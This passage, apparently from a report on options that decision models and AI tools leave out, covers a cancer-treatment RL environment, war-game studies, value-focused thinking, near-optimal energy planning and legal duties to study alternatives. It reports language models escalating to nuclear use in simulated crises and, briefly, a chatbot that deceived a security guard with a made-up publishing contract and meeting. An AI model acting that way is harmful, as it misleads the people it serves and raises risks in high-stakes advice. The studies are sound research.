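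The experts' lists did better elsewhere. Two coders compared each of the 40 alternatives with the answer the same model had usually chosen from the list. At least one coder saw a match in 28 cases, and both did in 20. Most alternatives combined listed answers or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that the lists also omitted consulting allies, sending private signals and asking for more information, so the experts knew about these options and had left them out for simplicity.

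The models could evidently go beyond the list, but did so only after someone added a line allowing it. The main results alone did not show that more than half of the arms-control answers might change.

### A cancer program that reads only two kinds of action

A person can act on any part of a model's answer, but software usually needs a *parser*, a program that converts text into one of the instructions the software accepts.

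Chen, Franco Valiente and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning*, used the records of 950 patients to build an environment in which language models practice choosing a first treatment. A model starts with a one-line summary of a patient and has a limited number of turns. It can write anything on each turn, but the parser recognizes only two actions: "investigate," which requests facts from the patient's record, and "recommend," which names a treatment and ends the case. If the parser finds neither, the turn is used up and nothing happens.

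The parser also rejects requests for a judgment. It accepts a question about the patient's kidney function, but not one about whether the patient is likely to tolerate chemotherapy. It will probably find no valid action in a model's proposal that a surgeon and an oncologist meet the patient before anyone decides, even though such a meeting might be sensible in a hospital.

Another program matches each accepted request to the most similar entry in the record and returns that entry, even when the requested fact isn't there. Suppose a model requests the result for a gene variant that makes a common chemotherapy drug dangerous, but nobody has tested the patient for it. The model might receive the result for a different gene. A doctor could order the missing test, but in this environment no time passes and nobody can order anything. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and their system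 records which entry it returned so that people can trace the mistake.

The recommendation is free text, so a model can name any treatment, but the scoring discourages some of them. A second language model awards up to five points each for gathering information, choosing a treatment and reasoning. The treatment points depend on how closely the recommendation matches what the patient's doctor chose, with substantial credit for equivalent treatments. A good treatment that the doctor never considered would probably score badly, so training would make the model less likely to suggest it. This scoring pushes a language model towards the same limit as the AI Clinician, which could learn only from treatments that doctors had given.

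Four oncologists worked through 34 of the cases in the same environment. They averaged 2.9 out of 5 for treatment, while the best trained model scored 3.4. This is probably because good doctors often disagree about treatment and lose points for it.

Every model in the published tests got a perfect score for format, so unreadable answers did no measurable harm. The limit on turns mattered more. GPT-5.2 ended about 17% of its runs without recommending anything, and each such run lost 0.4 points on a scale that goes up to 1. The best trained model, a much smaller one, averaged 0.61, while GPT-5.2 averaged 0.51. This penalty accounts for about two-thirds of the gap, so better medical choices explain only part of the small model's lead.

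### Tools and forms

When a language model acts through other software, it normally does so by calling *tools*. Each tool has a schema, a formal description of the inputs it accepts. The town might have one like this:

```
Tool:    schedule_flood_work
Inputs:  measure   "keep levee" or "raise levee"
         height    0 to 3 metres
```

The model can write the council a persuasive page about relocation, but this tool can schedule only levee work. If the tool also had a notes field, the model could mention relocation there, but the scheduling software would ignore it.

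Database forms have the same effect on people. Suppose a court's form for missed hearings offers only "fled" and "in custody". A clerk who knows that someone's bus broke down has to pick the nearest entry, and anyone who later studies the records will find no hearings missed because of a breakdown. The cancer environment makes the same kind of substitution automatically when it returns the nearest fact.

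General-purpose tools let a language model go much further beyond the listed options. A model that can send email could ask the bungalow owners whether they want to move, and one that can write and run programs could build a new cost model that includes relocation. How far a language model escapes a fixed list therefore depends largely on the tools people give it. There is good reason to keep some of those tools narrow, because a tool that can only schedule levee work can't mistakenly send eviction notices to forty families.

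### War games with a set menu

Researchers have often tested language models in simulated crises where the models choose from a list of moves. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models run invented nations. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, most models escalated, often suddenly, and a few games ended in nuclear strikes. Those models are now long out of date.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model chose one of 30 moves.

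| Kind of move | Number on the menu |
|---|---|
| Concessions and withdrawals | 8 |
| Return of all forces to their original positions | 1 |
| Diplomatic, economic and conventional military pressure | 11 |
| Nuclear signals, threats and attacks | 10 |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest move any model made was returning forces to their original positions, which accounted for about 7% of choices.

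The option list included concessions, so an omitted option doesn't explain why the models never made any. Payne suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to give in, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that the rules and scenarios gave a model that was trying to win little reason to concede. On each turn the side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. In one scenario the players were told that backing down would make their allies defect, and in another that success required "decisive nuclear action".

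The menu also had no move for a bargain. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 ended partly because the Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba while the United States agreed to remove its own from Turkey. A model in Payne's game could suggest such a trade in a public statement but had no move to carry it out. It could not apply pressure and offer a concession on the same turn either, although models proposed this kind of combination when Jensen and colleagues let them reject the list.

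Some of Payne's findings don't depend on the list of moves. All three models had the same list, yet they behaved quite differently. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 typically went no further than moving nuclear weapons forward, but with a deadline it typically went as far as threatening cities. The deadline games also used different scenarios, so the deadline may not be the whole cause. Three games reached all-out nuclear war, but GPT-5.2 caused two of these only because a rule for random accidents replaced its choice with a more extreme one.

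A game with a single decision separates the causes better. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), a model advises the only country with nuclear weapons and picks a level of pressure from 0 to 10, where 10 is a launch. The rules, menu and history stay the same, and only the language changes. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese rather than English. The menu can't be the cause of that difference, but it may be why the models answered at all. Several refused when asked directly whether to launch, and the scale has no option for declining to advise.

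### Whether the menu or the goal causes escalation

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) let AI players write their own moves rather than choose from a fixed list. At first, the players also set their own aims. They found ways out of the crisis, even after the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers instead told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

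Together with the two larger studies, this fills in all four combinations, though only roughly.

| | No goal of winning | Goal of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Players write their own moves | League and Dawson: no nuclear attacks | League and Dawson: nuclear attacks |
| Players choose from a menu | Jensen and colleagues: nuclear use in under 2% of escalation answers | Payne: nuclear use in 95% of games |

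The goal seems to matter more than the list of options. But the studies used different models and scenarios, and the last two figures aren't directly comparable. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two players choosing each turn. If every choice had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, almost half of such games would still include nuclear use.

League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and admit that they can't separate the two causes. They propose a few hundred games with one model and one scenario, varying only the menu and the goal. They argue that if the game's structure is the cause, earlier studies measured the game more than the models.

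### How similar different models' answers are

A council worried about one model's blind spots could ask several. This helps only if their answers differ.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to open-ended requests. The 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight different models on average, which the paper interpreted as a sign that models converge. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out that the count would be one if every model had its own distinct way of answering, and about 22 if answers did not depend on which model wrote them. Eight lies between these, and nobody knows what the count would be for 25 truly diverse writers.

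The *Artificial Hivemind* study also scored how similar pairs of texts were and treated any score above 0.8 as convergence. Answers to unrelated requests score about 0.11, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers to the same request typically score about 0.7 even when they express different ideas, and that 20% to 32% of such pairs exceed 0.8. A proposal to raise the levee and a proposal to move the houses might therefore count as nearly the same answer, because both are short advice about the same river. Some of the convergence still appears to be real, because pairs of answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas.

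Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers, and the rest used many rarer comparisons, including a pickpocket, a glacier and a candle. The river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, so people might favor it just as strongly. The researchers tried to collect human answers for comparison but discarded the responses because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

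If flood advice follows the same pattern, most answers will recommend a levee and a few will mention something unusual. Suppose an option appears in 7 of 750 answers, like the rarest metaphors that the researchers counted separately. A council that asked ten times would have about a 9% chance of seeing it. It would need about 250 answers to have a 90% chance. A computer could easily generate that many, but reading them would be tedious.

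Asking for several options at once may work better. Some of the 750 answers offered a choice of metaphors, and 26 of the 37 comparisons the researchers identified appeared only in those answers. Five models produced most of those answers, so differences between models may explain part of the gap.

### Getting more variety

People can also change how a model picks its words. A model assigns a probability to each possible next word and then draws one at random. One method, min-p sampling, excludes words that are much less likely than the most likely one, which is supposed to allow more randomness without producing nonsense. *Artificial Hivemind* found that 61% of pairs of answers still scored above 0.8 for similarity with min-p, and concluded that developers needed to change how they train models. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the min-p inventors' own tests with people don't show that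 it increases variety, so its failure is little evidence about other methods.

They tried rewording the request instead, for example by telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. The wordings that worked best reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas, a measure that gives rare ideas less weight, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance. The share of answers that didn't fit any one idea also roughly doubled, which makes both figures harder to interpret.

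Variety from run to run doesn't guarantee new options either. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) found that five older models gave answers with very different meanings when researchers repeated the same question, but the answers varied less when the question was how to respond to a specific incident. A council that asks how high to build the levee will likewise get many heights and few other ideas, even though the model has no fixed list of options.

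How much a second model adds also depends on the subject. In the tests by Jensen and colleagues, 27 of the 28 pairs of models differed significantly on escalation. No pair differed significantly on whether a state should acquire nuclear weapons, because every model advised against it at least 99% of the time. This agreement may simply mean the advice is good.

### Why a model may rarely suggest an option

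Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, blame the text models are trained on. Writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, and much less of it explains how to end a war or accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence depends on it, while officials express their doubts in private meetings that leave no text for a model to learn from.

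This is plausible, but Panda and Reddie didn't test it, and it can't be the whole explanation, because the players in League and Dawson's first games found ways out of a crisis and Gemini chose not to escalate in 58% of its answers to Jensen and colleagues. The idea may apply better to local knowledge. Engineers have published many reports on levees, but the families in the bungalows have mostly discussed moving at home. A model can suggest relocation because other towns have written about it, but it lacks the information that these families are willing to go unless someone includes it in the question.

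Models can also repeat history when circumstances call for something else. League and Dawson ran a set of Napoleonic war games in which France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. Running such a game a thousand times would only measure this tendency more precisely.

Training after pretraining can also make some options rarer. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2 held back in games without a deadline because human raters had rewarded it for avoiding aggressive answers. He can't confirm this from outside OpenAI, but the scoring in the cancer environment shows how such a preference could arise.

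### Whether AI advice creates an illusion of choice

In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) argues that AI can make people feel they are choosing a direction in life while weakening their ability to form and question their own aims. This can happen even when they have plenty of options, because the way the system ranks and describes those options leads people to see some futures as realistic and lose sight of others. In one of Ji's cases, a chatbot praised the poems that a security guard in China wrote in his spare time, promised him a publishing contract and sent him to a meeting that didn't exist.

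That case involves an invented option, which is nearly the opposite of a missing one. Schaeffer and colleagues' rewording experiment supports Ji's broader point more directly, since the answers became more varied in style without clearly containing more ideas. Someone who read ten of them could easily overestimate how many real alternatives there were. But the experiment was about metaphors, and it did not measure whether people become less able to choose for themselves.

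The management scholar Dariusz Jemielniak makes the related argument that AI weakens an organization's ability to question its own premises. In *Rationality, Augmentation, and the Limits of Critique*, Przegalinska replies that human organizations are often bad at this too. For example, NASA's routines before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger kept people from recognizing that something was going wrong. On this view, people working with AI should be compared with people working without it. The nuclear benchmark supports each side a little. The models almost always accepted the experts' lists, but once they had the chance to reject them, which the flood model cannot do, they did so in 40 of 136 answers.

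Villiger accepts that AI can help with easy choices, in which people can rank their options by value, because it finds options and facts quickly. People may reasonably stop at the options a model suggests when looking further probably wouldn't be worth it. But Villiger notes that they usually don't know how good the remaining options are, and the analysis assumes an unbiased AI. Real models strongly favor some answers, so a council that asks the same model whether any options are missing may be falsely reassured.

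Villiger thinks that when a choice is hard, meaning neither option is better overall, AI can only help people commit to one. Villiger also thinks AI can't make a choice rational if the experience would change what the person values. Moving uphill may be such a choice for a family that has lived by the river for three generations. A language model can list relocation as an option and estimate what a new house would cost, but on Villiger's account it can't work out for the family whether the move would be worth it.

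## Ways for people to find, record and reopen excluded options

Relocation is easiest to add to the flood model before anyone builds the model, when it takes one line in somebody's notes. Later, engineers have to estimate what relocation would cost and how much flood damage it would prevent, and the council has to admit that it spent a year comparing the wrong options. Much of the advice on omitted options is therefore about the first few meetings.

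### Aims before options

Ralph Keeney, a decision analyst at Duke University, thinks people often make the mistake of starting a decision by asking which of the options in front of them is best. In his *value-focused thinking*, they first list what they want to achieve and then ask what could achieve it. Keeney (2021) gives the steps as defining the decision, identifying the complete set of objectives, and then creating alternatives.

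Suppose a facilitator asks the townspeople what they want, and someone says "a higher levee". When asked why, the person says it would keep water out of the houses. When asked why that matters, the person says that floods kill people. Keeney calls the levee and the dry houses *means objectives*, because they matter only for what they lead to. Safety is a *fundamental objective*, which people want for its own sake. The group then asks what else would serve each fundamental objective. For safety, they fairly quickly think of relocation and warnings. Considering "being able to fish from the bank" gives them a new outcome category as well as new actions.

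The method works only if people can say what they want. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, tested this on three groups of business students. The first two groups listed their objectives in choosing a business school, and the third, who were looking for summer internships, listed what they wanted from one. The students then saw a master list of about 30 possible objectives, ticked those that mattered to them, and marked the ones they had already written down.

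| Average per student | Full-time students | Executive students | Internship seekers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable answers | 62 | 70 | 28 |
| Objectives ticked | 13.6 | 14.3 | 14.8 |
| Already on the student's own list | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Recognized only on the master list | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.9 |

The students had missed more than half of their own objectives. They may have ticked some objectives on the list only because they were hard to reject, since few people would deny wanting an internship that "is enjoyable to do". But many of the missed objectives mattered to them. The internship seekers later rated each objective from 1 to 9, giving an average of 7.4 to those they had written themselves and 6.8 to those they had only recognized. A decoy the researchers added, about mentoring other employees, got 2.9. Among the executive students, 35% had not written down the objective that they ranked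 first a week later.

More time didn't solve the problem for the internship seekers, who had a week to think and got a reminder halfway through. But Bond and colleagues studied only the lists, so they have no direct evidence that anyone chose a worse school or internship.

Siebert and Keeney (2015) reported five studies of important personal decisions in *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives*. In the first, where the full set of options wasn't obvious, people found less than half of their alternatives, and the ones they overlooked were on average as good as the ones they found. If the overlooked options also varied in quality as much as the others, the best option would be among them more than half the time. In the other four studies, using objectives as prompts increased the number and quality of the alternatives people created. Siebert (2016) found that experience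 also helped, and that the prompts improved the alternatives of both experienced and inexperienced people.

These studies are good evidence for value-focused thinking because they measured the options people came up with. But they covered personal decisions, in which one person's aims are enough. A council must consider families, anglers and warehouse owners whose aims conflict, and listing everyone's aims doesn't settle whose should count most.

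The way the facilitator asks also matters. According to *Improving the generation of decision objectives* (2010), people listed more objectives, without a loss of quality, when they saw the names of categories to think about. Challenging them to find more had the same effect if they were also warned that important ones were missing. A warning had done little for the students with the incomplete fault tree, but they were only asked to put a number on the catch-all, not to fill it in.

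People can get a first list of objectives from a language model with little effort. In *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, Simon and Siebert asked GPT-4o Mini for objectives in six decisions for which experts had already published careful lists. They scored the answers from 1 to 7 on nine qualities. The median score was 6.25 for understandability but only 2.75 for completeness. For evacuating large buildings, the model listed 20 objectives but omitted the risk to rescuers. A longer prompt that explained what makes a good list improved only 15 of 54 scores and lowered six. Keeney, who had written the expert list on evacuation, thought the model's lists were better than most individuals could produce but unfit for a serious analysis. The scores are out of date because much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o Mini, but a council can still use such a list as the students used the master list, to remind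 people of objectives they have left out.

### Drawing the problem together

After a round of interviews, an analyst still decides what the answers have in common. Problem-structuring methods leave more of that decision to the parties, who jointly draw a picture of the problem before anyone picks variables. One of the best known is soft systems methodology, which Peter Checkland and his colleagues developed at Lancaster University.

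The participants begin with a "rich picture", an untidy sketch of the people, places, money and disputes involved. In the flood town, it might show the bungalows, the anglers, an insurer who has stopped covering the street, and two councillors who aren't speaking to each other. They then write short definitions of what the system could be for, each from one party's point of view. An engineer might write "a system to keep the river off the land", and a family in a bungalow might write "a system to keep us safe without ruining us". For each definition, they sketch the activities it would require and compare them with what happens now. Finally, they look for changes that the parties could accept despite their different views.

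Buying homes clearly fits the family's definition but seems odd under the engineer's. If the engineer's definition had been the only one, the model would have excluded relocation before anyone listed possible actions.

Keeney did something similar for Seagate, a maker of disk drives that had bought about a dozen software firms and needed to give them a common purpose. He interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, then sent each one a list of their objectives and a draft diagram to correct. Arrows in the diagram showed which objectives helped achieve which others. The combined diagram had 39 specific objectives. The average executive had named 14 of them, or 36%, and only one had named more than half. When Keeney presented the diagram, the managers agreed that it described what the company wanted.

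This is a consultant's account of his own project, with no comparison group, and executives with different jobs would naturally mention different things. It still shows how much an analyst would have missed by interviewing only the boss.

The interviews took about 12 hours, which is little time for a company with annual revenues of $3 billion. A town would find it harder to gather busy people for several evenings, and those who come may not be the ones at risk. A drawing also doesn't do any calculations. Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* that such methods become harder to use when a system has a huge number of possible configurations, as an energy system does.

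### Searching near the cheapest plan

Once a model exists, its users can ask it for more than one answer. *Modeling to generate alternatives* is a way of finding plans that cost little more than the cheapest one but look very different. In its simplest form it has four steps:

```
1. Find the lowest cost:      minimize cost(x); call the result C
2. Allow a little more:       cost(x) <= 1.10 * C
3. Look for a new plan:       minimize w1*x1 + w2*x2 + ...
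                              while keeping to the limit in step 2
4. Change the weights (w) and repeat step 3
```

Here *x1*, *x2* and so on are amounts of the things in the plan, such as heat from each kind of equipment. A positive weight makes the search use as little of that thing as possible, and a negative weight makes it use as much as possible.

Suppose a campus needs 100 units of heat. Heat pumps cost 10 per unit, wood boilers 10.5 and a deep geothermal plant 12. With a limit of 10% above the lowest cost, the search finds these plans, among others:

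| Search | Heat pumps | Wood | Geothermal | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Cheapest plan with no heat pumps | 0 | 100 | 0 | 1,050 |
| As much geothermal as possible | 50 | 0 | 50 | 1,100 |

An ordinary run would return only the first plan. The neighbors might hate the noise of 100 units' worth of heat pumps, and they can say so when they see the second plan, even though the model has no outcome category for noise. The same search could have returned the levee with steps and a boat landing, as long as it cost no more than 10% extra. So near-optimal search is a good remedy for missing outcome categories.

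The 10% is a matter of choice. *Revealing design archetypes and flexibility in e-molecule import pathways* (2025) uses that figure, while Lombardi, van Greevenbroek and colleagues (2025), in *Near-optimal energy planning strategies with modeling to generate alternatives*, say that studies usually allow between 2% and 20%. In six studies they compared, even an extra 2% let the amount of wind power change by as much as 47% and solar by as much as 68%, measured against all the renewable capacity in the cheapest plan. These are the largest changes they found, not typical ones.

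### What 11 people at a German university preferred

At Ruhr University Bochum, Bergup and colleagues combined this search with Keeney's approach. The university aims for its campus, which uses about as much energy as 12,000 German households, to stop emitting greenhouse gases by 2045. The researchers first interviewed 16 people, including managers, students, staff and energy suppliers, about what they wanted from the energy supply. They turned the answers into 11 measures, such as running costs, land use and the number of truck deliveries.

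For most of these measures, they grouped the technologies that raised the measure most and those that raised it least, and had the model use as much or as little of each group as possible. They allowed extra costs of 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%. For comparison, they ran a conventional search that varied one technology at a time. Together with the cheapest plan, this made 691 plans. They then asked the participants how much weight each measure deserved, and ranked all the plans separately for each of 11 stakeholders (two people with shared responsibilities answered as one).

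The cheapest plan ranked between 50th and 200th, depending on the stakeholder. It was in the best tenth for only three of the 11 stakeholders, and no plan was in the best tenth for all of them. But every plan in any stakeholder's best tenth ran a deep geothermal plant at full capacity and used all the available waste heat from the university's data center. The university could therefore go ahead with the geothermal plant and the waste heat and keep debating the rest.

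The rankings are less precise than they look, because some of the 691 plans were duplicates. Some plans could also be expected to beat the cheapest one, since the researchers had searched along the participants' own objectives. Still, grouping technologies by those objectives covered a wider range than the conventional search did on four measures, including investment costs and the space equipment takes up on campus. The interviews therefore had some effect on which plans the model found.

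The participants also suggested using waste heat from a nearby wastewater plant and building a heat store, neither of which was in the model. Bergup and colleagues left both out because they lacked the technical and cost data. Several people wanted a measure of technical reliability, which the model couldn't provide.

Near-optimal search can find new combinations of the listed variables but never a new variable. In the flood model, a 10% limit would allow only the 2 m levee. A 100% limit would add the 1 m levee and doing nothing, but no limit could add relocation, even though it is cheaper than all three.

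A more thorough search doesn't change this. Most versions of the method give no measure of how many near-optimal plans they have missed. *G-ORACLE* (Hajikazemi and Steinke, 2026) describes one that does. It keeps an inner boundary around the plans it has found and an outer boundary that contains every near-optimal plan in the model. It searches where the two are furthest apart until the gap is small enough. In a model of Europe's electricity system, choosing where to search next took at most seven seconds per round, while the same step in an earlier method had taken over eight hours by round 94. But the guarantee in *G-ORACLE* covers only combinations of eight quantities: six kinds of generation and two of storage.

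The bigger burden is on people's attention. One study that Lombardi and colleagues describe produced more than 50,000 results. Bergup and colleagues report that participants in an earlier study of the Bochum campus found the large set of plans hard to interpret. Bergup and colleagues also lost participants from their own study, mainly for lack of time, and neither of the two energy suppliers they first interviewed took part in the second round. Finke (2025), who works on these methods, warns that the methods add complexity that isn't always necessary.

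Lombardi and colleagues answer this with five levels of effort. The first takes no computing. Modelers who haven't looked for near-optimal plans should write that they may have overlooked some. The second takes one or two model runs. If a report calls a technology indispensable, the modelers should search for the plan that uses the least of it within the cost limit and check whether the claim still holds.

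### A record of what the model leaves out

A single sentence of that kind is honest but doesn't help anyone find a particular option. The managers who used FORPLAN, the Forest Service's planning model, forgot what their own colleagues had excluded, which is a good reason to keep a more specific record.

The closest common practice is the *model card*, a short document in which developers describe a model's intended uses, the uses they advise against, and its test results. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed it in 2019. A record of exclusions would also state which actions, state variables and outcome categories the developers left out, why they did so, and what would make them reconsider.

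Here is one for an invented hospital tool that helps nurses prevent falls. The tool recommends a bed alarm, a low bed or hourly visits, based on the patient's age, medicines and earlier falls.

| Left out | Part of the model | Reason | Reconsider when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the patient's sleeping pills | Action | Nurses use the tool, and they can't change prescriptions | Pharmacists start using it |
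| Having someone sit with the patient all night | Action | Too few past cases to estimate the effect | The hospital has recorded 200 cases |
| Whether the patient gets up at night to use the toilet | State variable | Nurses write this in notes that the tool can't read | The record system adds a box for it |
| Strength that patients lose by staying in bed | Outcome category | Nobody measures it | Physiotherapists start measuring it |
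| A trip to the toilet before lights out | Action | The designers didn't think of it; a night nurse proposed it on March 3 | The falls committee replies, by April 15 |

A nurse can use the first row immediately by phoning the pharmacist. The last row matters most for options the designers never considered. The designers couldn't have written that row, so other people need a way to add to the record.

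There is a little evidence that documents of this kind affect what people notice. Karen Boyd (2021) gave 23 machine-learning engineers a deliberately problematic dataset and asked them to think aloud. Eleven of them also got a datasheet, a document describing where the data came from. They opened it, and they mentioned ethical problems earlier and more often than the other twelve. The study was small, and it was about data rather than missing actions. Noticing a problem is also easier than changing a decision, so the night nurse's colleagues might read the whole record and still set the bed alarm.

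Writing the first list of exclusions should take the designers an afternoon or two if they still remember their reasons. Keeping it up to date is harder. A company worried that lawyers will quote the list after an accident may also write something vague. Nurses won't read a forty-page list, so the exclusions most likely to matter at the bedside should come first.

### Letting people contest the list

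Existing rights to challenge automated decisions mostly concern individual cases. Article 22 of the European Union's data protection law lets people contest certain fully automated decisions about them. A homeowner with a comparable right could show that the flood model had the wrong height for her land. Correcting the height might get her a higher levee, but it wouldn't add relocation to the model's options.

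To contest the list, she would need a way to propose an entry and get a reasoned answer by a fixed date. The last row of the hospital record shows a small version of this process. The falls committee might add the nurse's suggestion to the tool, test it on one ward, or reject it because the evening shift has too few staff. If it is rejected, the committee's reason stays in the record, and the next nurse can point out that the shift now has two more people.

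Reviewing proposed options takes staff time, and opponents of a project can propose one alternative after another just to delay it. The committee could reasonably ask each proposer for a sentence on how the option would help, and refuse to reopen a rejected option unless something has changed. These rules would keep out some nuisance proposals, but also some good ones from people who can't yet explain why their idea would work.

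### The American duty to study alternatives

US federal agencies have had a legal duty of this sort since 1970, when the National Environmental Policy Act took effect. Under the Act, an agency that plans a major action with significant effects on the environment must first publish a statement of those effects and of the alternatives. The duty also covers private projects that need a major federal permit. In 1978, the White House's Council on Environmental Quality issued rules that required agencies to consider taking no action, and to explain briefly why they had eliminated any alternatives from detailed study. Outsiders had a right to comment on this record of excluded options.

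The duty has never covered options that nobody had thought of. In *Vermont Yankee* (1978), a case about nuclear power plants, the Supreme Court held that a statement need not include "every alternative device and thought conceivable by the mind of man". Agencies can also narrow the range of alternatives by how they describe a project's purpose. For example, relocation counts as an alternative if the purpose is "to reduce harm from floods", but not if it is "to raise the levee".

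Courts have sometimes required agencies to consider options they had excluded. The city of Marion, Illinois, wanted to dam a creek to supply itself and a neighboring water district. The Army Corps of Engineers defined the project's purpose as supplying both from a single source, so it never seriously studied using separate sources. After a lawsuit, a federal appeals court ruled in *Simmons v. US Army Corps of Engineers* (1997) that the Corps had to consider separate sources.

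This has since become harder. In 2023 Congress narrowed the duty to a "reasonable range" of alternatives that are feasible and meet the project's purpose, and set page limits and deadlines. The Council on Environmental Quality then repealed the rules it had set for all agencies, effective April 2025, and made the repeal final in January 2026. Agencies now rely on the law and their own procedures, some of which no longer require a draft for public comment. The law still requires an agency to invite comments on alternatives when it announces a full environmental statement. It also still mentions the no-action alternative, though it now specifically requires agencies to analyze the environmental harm of *not* going ahead.

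Court review also changed in May 2025, when the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about an 88-mile railway to carry oil out of a Utah basin. The Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies on how broadly and deeply to study effects and feasible alternatives. It added that a flaw in an environmental impact statement does not by itself justify overturning an approval. A family that wants a federal agency to consider relocation can still propose it and sue, but the agency now has to show only that the range of alternatives it chose was reasonable.

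Supporters of these changes have a point about delay. The Council found that full statements completed between 2010 and 2018 had taken four and a half years on average, and many ran to hundreds of pages. That average doesn't show how much time agencies spent on alternatives, because they also study wildlife, wait for funding and answer lawsuits. But a town that floods every few winters could easily flood again before such a study ended.

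### Medical software and high-risk AI

The main EU and US rules on AI and medical software require developers to describe a system's limits, but none of the provisions below requires them to list the options the system can't recommend.

The EU's AI Act comes fairly close to requiring developers to disclose the options a system excludes. Developers of high-risk systems must give users instructions covering the system's purpose, capabilities and limitations, and keep technical documents explaining the main design choices and assumptions and what the system optimizes. A conscientious hospital supplier might well mention in these documents that a dosing tool can't recommend antibiotics, but the Act doesn't explicitly require this, and the technical documents are for regulators rather than patients or nurses. The Act's right to an explanation covers the system's role in a decision and the main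 elements of that decision, so a patient could learn why a tool recommended one dose over another without hearing about a treatment the tool can't recommend. The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

In the United States, some software that advises doctors is exempt from regulation as a medical device if the doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations. In 2022 the Food and Drug Administration interpreted the exemption to cover software that lists options, but not software that gives a single instruction. In January 2026 it relaxed this for cases where only one option is clinically appropriate. The earlier interpretation gave developers a reason to show more than one option, but it didn't require them to explain what was missing from the list.

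Since 2025, separate federal rules have required certified health-record systems to give users background information on predictive tools, including known limitations and uses the developer advises against. In December 2025, the health department proposed dropping these requirements.

In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about reasonable alternatives to a recommended treatment. A doctor who takes the alternatives from a program's list could fail in this duty without noticing if the list omits a reasonable one. A record of what the program leaves out would make that less likely.

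### Whether longer lists make decisions worse

All these remedies tend to produce more options, and more options can lead to worse decisions. Redelmeier and Shafir (1995) gave doctors a description of a patient with a painful hip who was about to see a surgeon. Some doctors could also start one new drug, and others could choose between two. Those with two drugs were 19 percentage points less likely to start one. The second drug can't have made the first one worse, so the difficulty of choosing seems to have deterred some doctors.

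Having many options doesn't always make people choose worse or put off choosing. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010) combined 50 experiments on this effect and found an average close to zero, with large differences between experiments. Most of the experiments were about consumer goods, though, and shopping is a poor guide to decisions on a hospital ward at night. The experiment with doctors is closer to using a decision-support tool, and in it adding a single option did harm.

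But that harm came from having to choose among more options at the bedside. A hospital committee can compare thirty ways of preventing falls over several weeks and then give nurses three. The Bochum researchers also searched through 691 plans but concentrated on each person's best tenth, which is still about 69 plans, so anyone making the decision would need a much shorter list. If the committee records the other 27 options and why it dropped them, the night nurse can choose among three during her shift and argue about the rest at the next meeting.

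## Algorithms that detect or learn missing options

The night nurse's idea can reach the falls tool only if a committee reads it and somebody changes the software. Computer scientists have built programs that automate parts of this process. They range from programs that leave the ontology unchanged but sometimes withhold a recommendation to programs that add new actions and state variables to their own models.

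### Holding back a recommendation

A program can *abstain*, giving no recommendation when its estimates are too uncertain, or *defer*, handing the case to a person. *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues, 2026) describes an intermediate approach, in which the program returns a set of treatments that the data can't clearly separate and the doctor picks one. An ordinary recommendation is then a set of one, and deferral is a set containing every treatment on the list.

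Their *greatest lower bound* method needs a plausible range for each option's result. Here are invented ranges for the flooding town, in millions saved compared with doing nothing.

| Action | Estimated saving | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 0 | 0 |
| 1 m levee | 6 | 4 to 8 |
| 2 m levee | 8 | 6 to 10 |

The 2 m levee's range has the highest lower end, 6 million. The method keeps every option whose range reaches 6 million, so it returns both levees and drops "no action". If better records narrowed the ranges to half a million either side of the estimates, it would return only the 2 m levee. Relocation would save 12 million, but it can't appear in either set because better records don't add options to the program's list.

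If the ranges are valid, the set contains a best option from the list with at least the probability the designers chose, such as 90%, but an option not on the list could be better.

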